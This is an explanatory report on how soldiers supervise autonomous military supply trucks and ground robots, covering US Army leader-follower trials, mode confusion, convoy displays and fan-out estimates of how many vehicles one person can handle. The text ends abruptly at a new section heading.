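# Human supervision of autonomous military supply vehicles when operators cannot audit what the machines do

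## Autonomous supply convoys and the person who supervises them

An autonomous supply convoy is a group of military vehicles carrying ammunition, fuel, water or food, in which at least some of the vehicles drive themselves. Most of the self-driving vehicles are ordinary army trucks fitted with an autonomy kit, which consists of sensors, computers, actuators, and the software that steers and brakes. Armies are also trying out smaller uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), some about the size of a quad bike, for the last stretch to the front line. A supervisor, who is a soldier in the lead truck or at a screen some distance away, watches one or more of the vehicles and steps in when something goes wrong. The supervisor needs to know what each vehicle is doing, but can lose track in several ordinary ways. Someone standing next to a truck can redirect it, a spoken order may leave no record, and the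 unit may be unable to inspect the driving software.

### Why armies want soldiers out of the trucks

Roadside bomb attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan helped start the US Army's search for self-driving kits, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*. The Army Environmental Policy Institute's *Sustain the Mission Project* (2009) examined casualties in fuel and water convoys. According to the conclusions excerpted by DoD Energy Blog (2009), resupply casualties had been falling in Iraq since 2004 and rising in Afghanistan. The project proposed reducing the need for convoys by saving energy and producing water on site. Autonomous trucks would instead reduce the number of people in each convoy.

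The reduction in soldiers at risk depends on the convoy's design. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) compares three designs. In a "minimally manned" convoy, a soldier sits in the driver's seat of every following truck and monitors the automation, which puts 28 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. In a "partially unmanned" convoy, trucks with empty cabs follow a crewed lead truck, and the reduction is 37 percent. With nobody in any of the vehicles, it is 78 percent. RAND recommended starting with the first design, partly because a soldier already in the seat can take over when a truck halts at something its software cannot handle. Taking soldiers out of the cabs also removes the people best placed to see why a truck braked or swerved, so the supervisor has less direct knowledge in the designs that protect more soldiers.

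Drivers also need sleep, which limits how long trucks can run. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes trucks running around the clock, with a fresh crew taking over each time a convoy returns. It adds that the Army does not intend to shrink its truck companies this way, and that the freed soldiers would crew escort vehicles, rest or do other work. Kyle Bruner, then the Army project manager responsible for the trucks, described the benefit in a February 2024 briefing as "breaking the operator rest cycle constraint". A year later, Major General Michelle Donahue, who commanded the Army's sustainment centre, expected truck companies to raise their sustained throughput by 50 percent, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*. This forecast came before the second phase of testing had begun.

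Drones have since added to the case, because they can attack a vehicle on a route that no enemy soldier has reached. In an August 2026 exercise at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, drones attacked a driverless Ford F-250 as it tried to clear mines, and an automated turret on the truck shot them down, according to Military Times' *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (2026). A supply truck on the same road would face the same drones, probably without a turret.

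### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how involved a person is in a machine's actions. The example here is a single truck carrying artillery ammunition forward from a division's support area to a command post about ten kilometres behind the fighting.

- With a human *in the loop*, the truck waits for a person's approval or command before each relevant action. At a fork in the road it stops, and it takes the left branch only after the supervisor approves.
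- With a human *on the loop*, the truck takes the left branch by itself while the supervisor watches and can intervene.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the truck drives the route and nobody is in a position to intervene, either because nobody is watching or because no command would reach it.

The same truck can move between these conditions during one trip. If the radio link fails halfway, a supervisor who was on the loop is now out of the loop, even though nobody chose this.

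The phrases also apply to particular functions, so more than one may describe the same vehicle. In October 2026 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran four armed UGVs as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator sent them to an area, and they moved and detected targets autonomously, but none could fire until a human approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The human was in the loop for firing but at most on the loop for driving. Firing falls under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and gets most of the public argument, but a supply vehicle spends nearly all its time driving.

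### The American truck programmes

Kits that automate existing army trucks go back at least to the Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System, which Lockheed Martin built and the Army demonstrated at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2014. In 2017 the Army set up a larger trial, Expedient Leader Follower. In a leader-follower convoy, uncrewed trucks repeat the path of a crewed lead vehicle. The trial used Oshkosh's Palletized Load System (PLS), a heavy truck that loads and unloads its own cargo. Robotic Research, a Maryland company, received a three-year, $49.7 million contract for the kits in 2018, according to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*.

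From September 2020 the Army put the equipment on every truck of the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. A PLS company has 60 trucks. Two soldiers in a lead truck could bring four others behind them, Johnson and colleagues wrote, and the Army planned to extend this to nine followers in the 2030s and to equip all six of its active-duty PLS companies. (A sergeant in the company was already describing nine as a feature of the trucks in 2022, so accounts of what the kit could do at that point differ.)

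The company took its trucks to the National Training Center in the California desert in April 2022. The trucks drove close to 200 miles there with nobody aboard and about 200 more with passengers who did not touch the controls, according to Aerotech News' *Autonomous vehicles make debut at the National Training Center* (2022). Before that trip, the fleet had covered more than 281,000 miles, of which about 2,100, or less than 1%, were fully autonomous with no driver on board. Five years into the programme, there was still little experience of supervising a truck with an empty cab.

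In 2023 the Army began paying the contractors to wind the programme down and turn the robotic trucks back into ordinary ones. The programme's replacement, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), started from commercial products. The Army ran the competition with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In December 2023 Robotic Research, Neya Systems and Carnegie Robotics won agreements worth $14.8 million to build four prototypes each (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). By early 2025 only Carnegie Robotics and Forterra (formerly Robotic Research) remained (Molinelli, 2025, *US Army awards prototype contracts for Autonomous Transport Vehicles but future uncertain*).

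The Army chose Carnegie Robotics in spring 2026. On 3 June it asked that company alone to submit a proposal for a ten-year production contract by 12 June. SamSearch's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) reproduces the notice. The Army does not appear to have announced an award since. The notice calls for three driving modes. In a convoy, the truck moves autonomously as part of a formation. In teleoperation, a soldier drives it by remote control. In waypoint navigation, it follows a pre-planned route, possibly with no crewed vehicle nearby. The supervisor's work differs a good deal between these modes, since a teleoperator makes every steering decision while the supervisor of a truck on a waypoint route may make none.

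The Army now aims to give prototypes to a first unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, roughly spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. The date has changed several times. In February 2024 Bruner was aiming for fiscal 2026, and a year later officials spoke of 2027, if budgets allowed. In early 2026 the plan was for early fiscal 2028, as Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* reported, before the Army brought it forward again. The new date may slip too, since the Army has already cancelled its Robotic Combat Vehicle and, before that, saw the much larger Future Combat System fail, as Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* noted in November 2026. Even if the Army meets the date, it will deliver only prototypes for one company of truck drivers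 to learn on.

### Smaller vehicles, and programmes elsewhere

Much of the new activity in 2026 concerned vehicles smaller than a PLS. On 11 August the Army named six vendors for its Infantry Last Tactical Mile programme (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). The "last tactical mile" is the dangerous ground between support units and the forward lines. Each vendor is to deliver four prototypes, which an Army unit will try out in early 2027 to inform a decision on production (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*). The vehicles are to carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. The Army wants them to work beyond line of sight, so the supervisor will often see only what the vehicle transmits.

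A parallel effort, Project Sustainment, covers medium-sized supply vehicles, including one that soldiers will be able to direct by voice. American Rheinmetall and the vehicle maker Harbinger, partners in that effort, are developing cargo trucks with no cab and no manual steering, according to New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics*. Such trucks cannot accommodate RAND's cautious first step, a soldier in the driver's seat who can take the wheel, so whoever supervises them has to do so through an interface.

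Soldiers in Hawaii tested uncrewed vehicles from six companies, and their control systems, between 4 and 13 November 2026. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that the Army plans up to six follow-on prototype agreements, worth up to $2 million each. The companies have about 45 days to improve their machines before an operational assessment, after which the Army may buy from up to three of them. The weaknesses officials described were mechanical. Some vehicles could not cope with the jungle terrain, and others were too top-heavy to stay stable. Cold-weather trials of supply robots are to follow at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

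Germany is working on the same problem with some of the same equipment. Its project InterRoC (Interoperable Robotic Convoy) uses Rheinmetall trucks with autonomy kits supplied by the United States. Shephard reported that in a two-week trial at the Grafenwöhr training area in Bavaria, a mixed convoy of five German and American trucks drove 1,051 kilometres autonomously and ran for more than 75 minutes at a stretch without manual intervention. The German follower truck kept a backup driver in the cab throughout, so the trial provides a good deal of evidence about whether trucks from two armies can drive together, but much less about how they would perform with a remote supervisor. Ukraine is further along in one respect, since it already sends ground robots on supply and evacuation runs in combat.

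### Watching, stopping and auditing

A supervisor who is "on the loop" can watch the vehicle and intervene. Neither requires understanding what the vehicle is doing, so being on the loop does not guarantee control. Watching, intervening and understanding are therefore best treated as separate abilities.

Watching means receiving current information about a vehicle, such as its position, speed or camera picture. Stopping means being able to make it halt. Auditing means establishing what the vehicle did, why, and on whose instruction, from evidence that can be checked. A supervisor can have any of these abilities without the others. If a truck's radio receiver fails while a drone films it from above, the supervisor can watch the truck but not stop it. A supervisor with a working stop button and a blank screen can stop the truck but not watch it. Someone who reads the logs a week later may be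 able to audit the whole trip without having been able to watch or stop any of it.

An audit has to answer four questions:

1. What is the vehicle doing? Its position is only part of this. A stationary truck might be waiting for the truck ahead, planning a detour, or broken.
2. Why is it doing that? Some sensor reading, rule or setting produced the behaviour.
3. On whose instruction? Someone gave the order now in force, and that person may or may not have had the authority to give it.
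4. How can anyone check the answers? A status message from the vehicle is a start, but it may repeat the vehicle's own mistake.

Control is *legible* when the people responsible can see which instruction is in force, who gave it and what the vehicle will do next. Involving a human in each decision does not by itself make control legible. A supervisor who must approve every turn but cannot find out why the truck selected it has to guess whether to approve it.

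Suppose a sergeant in a lead truck is bringing four uncrewed trucks along a road at night, and the third one stops at a bend. The sergeant's screen shows the truck's position and a red light, so the sergeant halts the other three to keep the convoy together. Monitoring and stopping the trucks have both worked, but the convoy is now sitting still on a supply route, which is the vulnerability RAND warned about. The sergeant has to decide quickly why the truck stopped. If there is a rock in the road, someone should steer the truck around it by remote control. If the sensors registered a cloud of dust as a wall, the truck can drive on. But if a military policeman at the bend pressed the stop button on the truck's side because he had just seen what looked like a mine, driving on is the worst thing the sergeant could order.

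All three produce the same red light. A message reading "obstacle" would not identify the cause, because the software that generates it may have mistaken dust for a wall. A picture from the truck's camera might rule out the dust, and an entry recording who pressed the button, and when, would show whether it was the policeman. If the equipment provides neither, and nobody at the bend answers the radio, the sergeant has to send a soldier back along the road on foot to look.

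## How a follower truck drives and what the supervisor sees

The sergeant's screen can show only what the trucks measure and transmit. Alberto Lacaze, president of Robotic Research, described the equipment in slides for the *NDIA 2017 Tactical Wheeled Vehicle Conference*. The autonomy kit plans the driving, and a "by-wire" kit moves the steering, throttle and brakes electronically. Soldiers set up and monitor the trucks through a separate commander's interface, which has its own radio link.

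### Following the leader's path

As the lead truck drives, it records points along its path and sends them wirelessly to the trucks behind, which follow them. Major Benjamin Hormann, an Army project officer for the trials, called the points "pellets" that the followers "gobble up", according to Military Times. The points record the leader's path but not the reason for it, so if its driver swerves around a pothole, the followers swerve too, and they would also copy a swerve made by mistake. The followers do not stop at stop signs on their own.

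Each follower has to work out where it is relative to these points. Bernard Theisen, an Army robotics official, explains in GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks* that the Army assumes satellite navigation will be missing, since the enemy may jam or fake the signals and the Army sometimes jams them itself. Besides satellite navigation, the trucks use inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation), wheel sensors and a digital compass. They map their surroundings with lidar, a laser scanner, and share the maps along the convoy. If a truck's position is still too uncertain, it can track the truck in front.

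Without an outside reference, small errors in the inertial measurements add up, and the estimated position drifts from the true one. Sideways drift matters most. Lacaze told GPS World that the exact distance between military trucks is not very important, but that each should stay within one tyre width of the leader's tracks, for example because engineers have cleared the road of mines. Army requirements listed in NDIA's *What is The Correct Level of Autonomy?* (2015), slides from a defence-industry conference, put the limit at nine inches (about 23 cm).

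The Army's limit is demanding. *GPS-Independent Autonomous Vehicle Convoying with UWB Ranging and Vehicle Models* (Thompson, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a system that measured distances by radio and used neither satellite positioning nor communication between the vehicles. At following distances of 10 to 50 metres, it reproduced the leader's path to within 1 to 5 metres, or roughly 4 to 22 times the limit. Using maps can be much more accurate. *Sharing the Load* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with two cars on gravel roads, in which relying on maps alone added only about 5 cm of error compared with measuring the leader directly.

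Errors can also build up along the convoy if each truck copies the truck in front instead of the leader's recorded points. If nine followers each stray 10 cm to the left of the truck ahead, the last one is 90 cm off the leader's track. (If the errors are independent and as likely to go left as right, the typical total is closer to 30 cm, because such errors grow with the square root of the number of trucks.)

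A supervisor is unlikely to notice drift, because the truck steers to keep its estimated position on the path and a map display normally plots the same estimate. A truck that is a metre outside the cleared strip can therefore appear exactly on the path. Catching the error requires a second measurement, such as a lidar reading of the truck ahead, or a person looking at the road.

Once the follower has a position, its computer compares it with the path and sends commands to the by-wire kit. Steering corrects the sideways error, while throttle and brakes control the spacing. The 2015 requirements let the convoy commander set a gap of 10 to 150 metres between trucks. *Constant Time-Delay Leader Following with Neural Networks and Invariant Extended Kalman Filters* (2026) develops another approach, which keeps a fixed delay so that the follower is always where the leader was a certain number of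 seconds ago. With a delay of 5.4 seconds, a follower is 60 metres behind at 40 km/h but only 30 metres at 20 km/h. A supervisor who expects a fixed gap might mistake the changing gap for a fault.

A truck may also fail to do what its computer commands, perhaps because of a worn brake or a slippery road. The supervisor can spot this more easily if the display shows the intended and measured values side by side. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021), a study of civilian trucks that shield road crews from traffic, reproduces part of a log that contains both values. It records the follower's actual heading (about 103.5 degrees) next to the desired one (105.1) ten times a second.

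Meanwhile, the follower's own sensors check for obstacles and monitor the spacing. *Autonomous Ground Resupply Autonomy Kit* (Schneider, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes followers that reproduce the leader's trajectory, keep to the convoy's constraints and avoid obstacles. These aims can conflict. On a road where only a strip has been cleared of mines, a follower that steers around a fallen branch may drive onto a mine, but if it stops, it holds up every truck behind it. An alert saying "avoiding obstacle" would do little to reassure a supervisor who knows about the mines.

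Holes are particularly hard to detect at speed. Lacaze's slides list them as a challenge and give the solution as "We have a manned leader". The leader's driver steers around the hole and the followers copy the detour. This seems reasonable for a hole that is already there, but it doesn't help with one that appears after the leader has passed. The supervisor may get an alert if the follower's sensors detect the new hole, but if they miss it, the display looks normal until the truck drives in.

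A follower can also lose the truck it is following. The NDIA slides describe a case where a roadside bomb damages the front follower of a pair. The rear follower is undamaged, but it loses its signal, stops quickly and waits for orders. After soldiers secure the area, the convoy commander reprograms the undamaged truck to join the next group. The crews in the slides are close enough to see what happened, but on a map both followers would just be stationary, so a distant supervisor would need some way to tell a damaged truck from an undamaged one that has lost its leader.

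### Waypoint navigation and teleoperation

For waypoint navigation, someone either programs the path in advance or drives it once so the truck can replay it. Lacaze told GPS World that his company had set up cases where the leader drove the road months before the followers. Robotics researchers call a version of this method "teach and repeat". *Sharing the Load* explains that each stored position comes with a local map, so a robot can find its place using cameras, lidar or radar without a satellite signal.

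Most of the supervisor's work then happens before the trip. Somebody has to choose a path, check that it is still passable and load the right one. During the trip, the supervisor may have nothing to do except watch for an alert.

A stored path may be months out of date, whereas a convoy follower crosses ground that the leader crossed seconds or minutes ago. Theisen notes that a bridge could be destroyed overnight, or a building could collapse and block the road. If the supervisor's map is as old as the path, the truck appears to be making good progress until its sensors detect the rubble. Drift is also a bigger problem when there is no truck ahead to track.

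In teleoperation, the soldier sees through the truck's cameras. The view from that truck is good, but driving it takes most of the soldier's attention, which limits how many other trucks they can watch. Both the picture and the steering command arrive late. With a total delay of half a second, a truck at 40 km/h travels another 5.6 metres before the soldier's command takes effect, not counting the soldier's reaction time. *Soldier Machine Interface for Vehicle Formations* (Cosenzo, Capstick and colleagues, Army Research Laboratory, 2009) adds that the operator may have to answer the platoon leader while driving. Military Times reported that soldiers at Fort Polk asked for grid lines on the camera picture to improve their awareness of the surroundings and had them 90 days later.

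The supervisor can notice a frozen or missing picture, but a delayed picture may look normal. A time stamp on each frame would help the supervisor notice the delay.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a vehicle is in one mode but it is in another. The person then wrongly predicts what the vehicle will do next, even if all the equipment works as designed.

It is easy to mistake a truck's mode when the truck is stationary. The 2015 requirements called for at least four modes: off, manual drive, leader and follower. Suppose a convoy halts and a soldier walks between two uncrewed trucks to check a load, believing that both are off. They are actually in follower mode and have stopped only because the leader has. The lead driver then rolls forward ten metres to clear a junction, and the truck behind the soldier starts moving towards him. Its obstacle sensors should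 stop it, but he is now relying on them without having meant to.

More modes create more chances for this kind of mistake. Theisen said the leader-follower trucks could drive independently, under remote control or behind a lead vehicle (Wakefield, 2021, *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*). According to GPS World, the first truck can also be under remote control or on a waypoint route while the others follow it. The term "leader-follower mode" therefore doesn't specify whether anyone is in the lead cab.

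People can also know which mode a truck is in but be wrong about which truck it is following. A Robotic Research executive said in an article on Forterra's site that any truck with the kit can take over as leader. In the roadside-bomb case, the unharmed truck ends up following a different group. If its original crew has not heard about the change, they will expect the truck to come with them when they drive off, and if the new crew has not heard either, they will not expect it to pull out behind them.

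A display can make mode confusion worse if it shows the mode the supervisor last requested instead of the one the truck has confirmed. Suppose a soldier steers a truck around a fallen tree by remote control and then orders it back into follower mode, but the order never arrives. The screen shows "follower" while the truck is still waiting for steering commands. Cosenzo and colleagues list what an operator needs to know about each vehicle, including its speed, fuel, heading and position in the formation. Driving mode is not on the list, although their menu has a separate entry for "States & Modes". In its accounts of the trials, the Army does not say how often soldiers confused the modes.

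### What the lead crew cannot see

Suppose that a convoy has the nine followers the Army is aiming for, and that every truck is 10 metres long, with 50-metre gaps between them. The front of the last truck is then 9 × (10 + 50) = 540 metres behind the front of the leader. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, it reaches any given point about 49 seconds later. The figures change a lot with the number of trucks and the gap:

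| Followers | Gap between trucks | Last truck's distance behind leader | Delay at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 m | 240 m | 22 s |
| 9 | 50 m | 540 m | 49 s |
| 4 | 150 m | 640 m | 58 s |
| 9 | 150 m | 1,440 m | 130 s |

The crew in the cab might see the nearest follower or two in the mirrors, and perhaps none on a bend or in dust. Cosenzo and colleagues noted that leaders still relied on mirrors and on looking out of the windows, despite their digital tools.

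Suppose a shell leaves a crater in the road 30 seconds after the leader has passed. The leader is already 333 metres beyond it. Followers pass at intervals of 5.4 seconds, so five have passed the spot safely and the sixth is about 27 metres short of the crater. If a loaded truck can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 15 metres to stop, so the sixth truck has to start braking within about one second. The lead crew cannot get an alert, understand it and send an order in that time, so the truck's own sensors have to detect the crater.

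If they do, the last four trucks stop while the leader and the first five followers drive on. Twenty seconds later, the gap between the two groups has grown by 222 metres. The lead crew probably cannot see any of this directly, so they depend on the display.

An earlier Army display gave each vehicle's distance from the leader as text. Cosenzo and colleagues report that it did badly in a field experiment because operators couldn't take in the text while the vehicle was moving. The map also lacked detail when an operator needed to see the whole mission area. Their new design draws a box on the map where each follower should be. The box is blue if the truck is within limits, yellow if it is outside them and red if it is far outside. If a truck strays, a line connects the box to its reported position. In the crater example, four boxes would move on without their trucks and change colour.

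This should make the split hard to miss, though the 2009 report only describes the design and a simulator for testing it, and gives no experimental results. The users had also said that they wanted to know *whether* a vehicle was out of formation, not how far out it was. That seems right for a first alert. To decide what to do next, the crew would need more:

- The reason each truck stopped, such as an obstacle, a mechanical fault, a stop button or the loss of the truck ahead. (With learned driving software, a reliable reason may be hard to get.)
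- The mode that each truck has confirmed, and which truck it is following.
- The age of each report. At 40 km/h, a truck can be 111 metres from where it was ten seconds ago, which is nearly two places along the convoy.
- The measured distance to the truck ahead, next to the distance implied by the two position estimates. If these disagree, at least one position is probably wrong.
- A camera picture from the truck where the convoy broke.

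The 2009 design covers some of this. It includes obstacles, malfunctions and a "system confidence" score between 0 and 1, which combines the confidence of several navigation methods running in parallel. A falling score might warn the crew about drift that the map does not show. But the score does not identify which method is failing, and it stays high if all the methods have high confidence in wrong results.

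### The 41st Transportation Company's trials

The company at Fort Polk had three-quarters of the Army's leader-follower trucks, according to Military Times, and took them on a three- to five-day training mission each month. The developers updated the software every 90 days based on the soldiers' feedback, according to the article on Forterra's site. They added a function for forming the trucks into a column and parking them in a line, and another that let a convoy with trailers reverse without a soldier getting out to insert a locking pin. The frequent updates presumably made the trucks more useful, but soldiers had to keep relearning what the trucks would do.

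Johnson and colleagues wrote that the system worked by day or night, on roads and across country, in all drivable weather, and that the convoys performed as if every truck had a full crew. This looks too generous. Hormann said that a human driver could take over when an obstacle or a broken-down vehicle blocked the way, but Johnson, who commanded the company, and her co-authors do not report the number of takeovers, which would help in judging their claim. The trials do show that an ordinary truck company could train with these vehicles and run convoys with them. They provide much less evidence of how well a supervisor could diagnose a problem in an empty truck.

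The mileage does not settle this either. The 2015 requirements asked for an average of at least 15,000 miles between failures serious enough to abort the system. Even if the fleet had no such failures in its 2,100 or so miles with nobody on board, the usual statistical rule of thumb would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the average was above 700 miles. The company's kits may never have been meant to reach 15,000. In 2017 the Army's chief of staff rejected a seven-year development plan and asked for something "good enough, fast enough, cheap enough" within 36 months, according to *Application of Expedient Leader-Follower Technology to an Infantry Brigade Combat Team* (Bobzin, Leichty and Winkler, 2019).

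Accounts also differ on how many trucks followed each leader. In the 2015 slides, a leader could have three to seven followers, and the plan was for three. Bobzin and colleagues gave a range of three to nine. Theisen told GPS World that three was normal, though potentially any number could follow. Hormann described nine as typical at around the time Johnson and colleagues reported four. In January 2022, a Robotic Research executive said a typical convoy had seven or eight vehicles. Two years later, Bruner again described four followers, this time for the replacement programme.

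Most of these figures are consistent if nine followers was a planning target and four was the number used in practice. A squad has ten trucks, so one leader with nine followers would move the whole squad. Hormann's "typically" is harder to explain, but he may have been describing the intended convoy, or the company may have sometimes run longer ones. Johnson commanded the company, so her figure of four is probably the better guide to what the soldiers practised. With four followers and 50-metre gaps, the last truck is 240 metres behind the leader, less than half the distance in a nine-follower convoy.

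## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Nine follower trucks would strain a lead crew's attention, because every truck needs help now and then and a supervisor can usually sort out only one problem at a time. Robotics researchers use a figure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build the estimate from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then spends putting it right. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the person's time:

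interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time)

If the share is one ninth, nine robots fill the person's time completely. Fan-out is the inverse of the share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the person is currently helping, while the others run by themselves.

Suppose a truck can run for 8 minutes before it needs 1 minute of attention. The fan-out is 8 ÷ 1 + 1, or nine trucks. If the trucks stop just as often but the display doesn't show why, and the supervisor needs 4 minutes to diagnose and clear each stop, the fan-out falls to 8 ÷ 4 + 1, or three trucks. If only one stop in three is unexplained, the average intervention takes 2 minutes and the fan-out is five, a loss of almost half the supervisor's capacity.

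In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran unaided, but the results were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. A soldier who distrusts a truck will likewise check on it more often than necessary, so the real fan-out will be lower than the truck's engineers calculated.

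Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. They found that entering the command was a minor part when one person had several robots. The sergeant with the red light takes a second or two to press "resume" and spends nearly all the interaction time deciding whether to press it. Checking also takes longer as the number of robots grows, so the formula overestimates how many robots one person can supervise in a large group if it uses an interaction time measured with a small one.

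Fan-out can also rise without making the fleet more useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next problem, which increases its neglect time. If the trucks in the example halve their speed from 40 to 20 km/h, they can run unattended for 16 minutes instead of 8, and the fan-out rises from nine to 17. One truck is always stopped for attention, so the supervisor has either eight trucks moving at 40 km/h or 16 at 20 km/h. Both fleets cover 320 truck-kilometres an hour, but the slower one exposes almost twice as many trucks to attack.

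### Trucks that wait their turn

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor notices each problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct this by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If each truck in the example waits for 1 minute on average, the fan-out drops from nine to five.

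Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their planned routes automatically, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13. Three people used each of four planning aids, which ranged from a table of text to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

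Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the operator wasn't working on anything else. Unnoticed problems made up a larger share of the waiting in the busier session (72 percent) than in the quieter one (63 percent), so boredom does not fully explain why operators missed them.

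Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent in the busier session. The cut was 36 percent even with the most automated aid, which left the operator on the loop for firing. Another aid highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used this aid, so the evidence is weak, but a helpful display could plausibly distract operators in this way.

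The same percentages would reduce nine trucks to between three and six. This is a rough guide because the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission and drones have different problems from trucks. Cummings and Mitchell treat the corrected formula as an upper limit. They also cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. On that basis, a supervisor should have six of the example trucks, even before allowing for waits.

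Even this assumes that the supervisor has no other work. A supervisor can spend the time that one robot leaves free on other robots or on other tasks (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*). A convoy commander also has to answer the radio, follow the route and watch for ambushes. If these tasks take half of the commander's time, the commander can supervise about half as many trucks.

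### When one truck stops the others

Both versions of the formula treat the vehicles as independent. When one of four drones needs a new plan, the other three keep flying. In a single-file convoy on a narrow road, a stopped truck blocks every truck behind it, and the commander may halt the ones in front to keep the convoy together.

Suppose that nine follower trucks each run for an average of 8 minutes before needing help, and that the whole convoy halts every time one does. The convoy then drives for an average of only 53 seconds between halts. If each halt lasts 1 minute, the convoy is moving 47 percent of the time. Yet the basic formula gives a fan-out of nine, which implies that one supervisor can handle all nine trucks.

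| Time to clear each stop | Fan-out, independent trucks | Fan-out with a 1-minute wait | Time a nine-follower convoy spends moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 | 5 | 47% |
| 2 minutes | 5 | 3.7 | 31% |
| 4 minutes | 3 | 2.6 | 18% |

To keep this convoy moving 90 percent of the time with 1-minute halts, each truck would have to run for an average of 81 minutes without help, about ten times as long as in the example. With 4-minute halts, the average would have to be 5.4 hours. These figures may be within reach on easy ground. A nine-follower convoy with 4-minute halts needs to average 36 minutes between halts, and the German and American trucks at Grafenwöhr drove for more than 75 minutes at a stretch without manual intervention. However, that was a good stretch on a training area rather than an average, and the convoy was shorter.

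One cause can also affect all the trucks directly. If jamming makes nine trucks lose their positions at once, and each needs 1 minute of attention, the last truck waits 8 minutes before the supervisor reaches it. At 4 minutes each, it waits 32 minutes. The supervisor can make these waits much shorter by recognising that the nine alerts have one cause and one solution, but a display that lists them as nine separate faults makes this harder.

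### A soldier in every cab

RAND's preferred interim arrangement puts a soldier in every following truck to monitor its automation, so no monitor has to supervise more than one truck. By RAND's percentages, for every 100 soldiers now at risk in a convoy, this arrangement leaves nine more at risk than a convoy with no one in the following trucks.

In return, the convoy has someone on the spot to deal with whatever the automation cannot. McKay (2020), the study's lead author, judged that the Army could already adapt this arrangement for towns and highways, while followers with nobody aboard might be ready for highways in 2019 at the earliest. RAND also considered places with poor roads, few markings and herds of animals, where a truck tested on well-kept streets would often get stuck. These are good reasons for the choice, although the judgement about readiness is more than six years old.

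McKay also expected automation to change how supervision is divided. A convoy commander might have fewer vehicles to look after, while the crew of a lead truck with empty followers would have more. The remaining soldiers could face a higher mental load because they would take on extra tasks, many involving sensing and decisions. The Army would need more senior drivers and fewer beginners.

A monitor in a follower truck may have the opposite problem of too little to do. With 8 minutes between interventions, the monitor is fairly busy. If the trucks improve to the 81 minutes that a nine-follower convoy needs, the monitor could sit through more than an hour of uneventful driving and then have a few seconds to react. RAND's arrangement also cuts the soldiers in the cab from two to one, so the monitor has nobody to talk to or share the watch with.

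Psychologists call the ability to keep looking out for rare events *vigilance*. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose awareness of a situation when they have too much to do, and also when they have too little, because they become bored and complacent. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* that long periods of routine monitoring make people disengage, and that a rare hazard then demands a great deal from them at once.

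RAND recognised the risk. McKay calls human factors design (fitting equipment to the people who use it) the major technical drawback of putting a monitor in each truck. The truck has to convey what its sensors perceive, give warnings through more than one sense, and communicate with people outside. Better warnings should help with hazards the truck detects, but they can't help with a hole its sensors have missed. Spotting such hazards is one of the main reasons for having a person in the cab.

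Another approach is to have the soldier watch for threats to the convoy. Experiments with Convoy Active Safety Technologies (CAST), an Army system that took over part of the work of convoy driving, indicated that operators could give more attention to the security of the area around them. This makes the convoy safer from attack and probably keeps the soldier more alert than staring at the truck ahead. However, a soldier who is scanning for an ambush isn't checking whether the truck has detected a hole in its path.

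### What workload experiments measure

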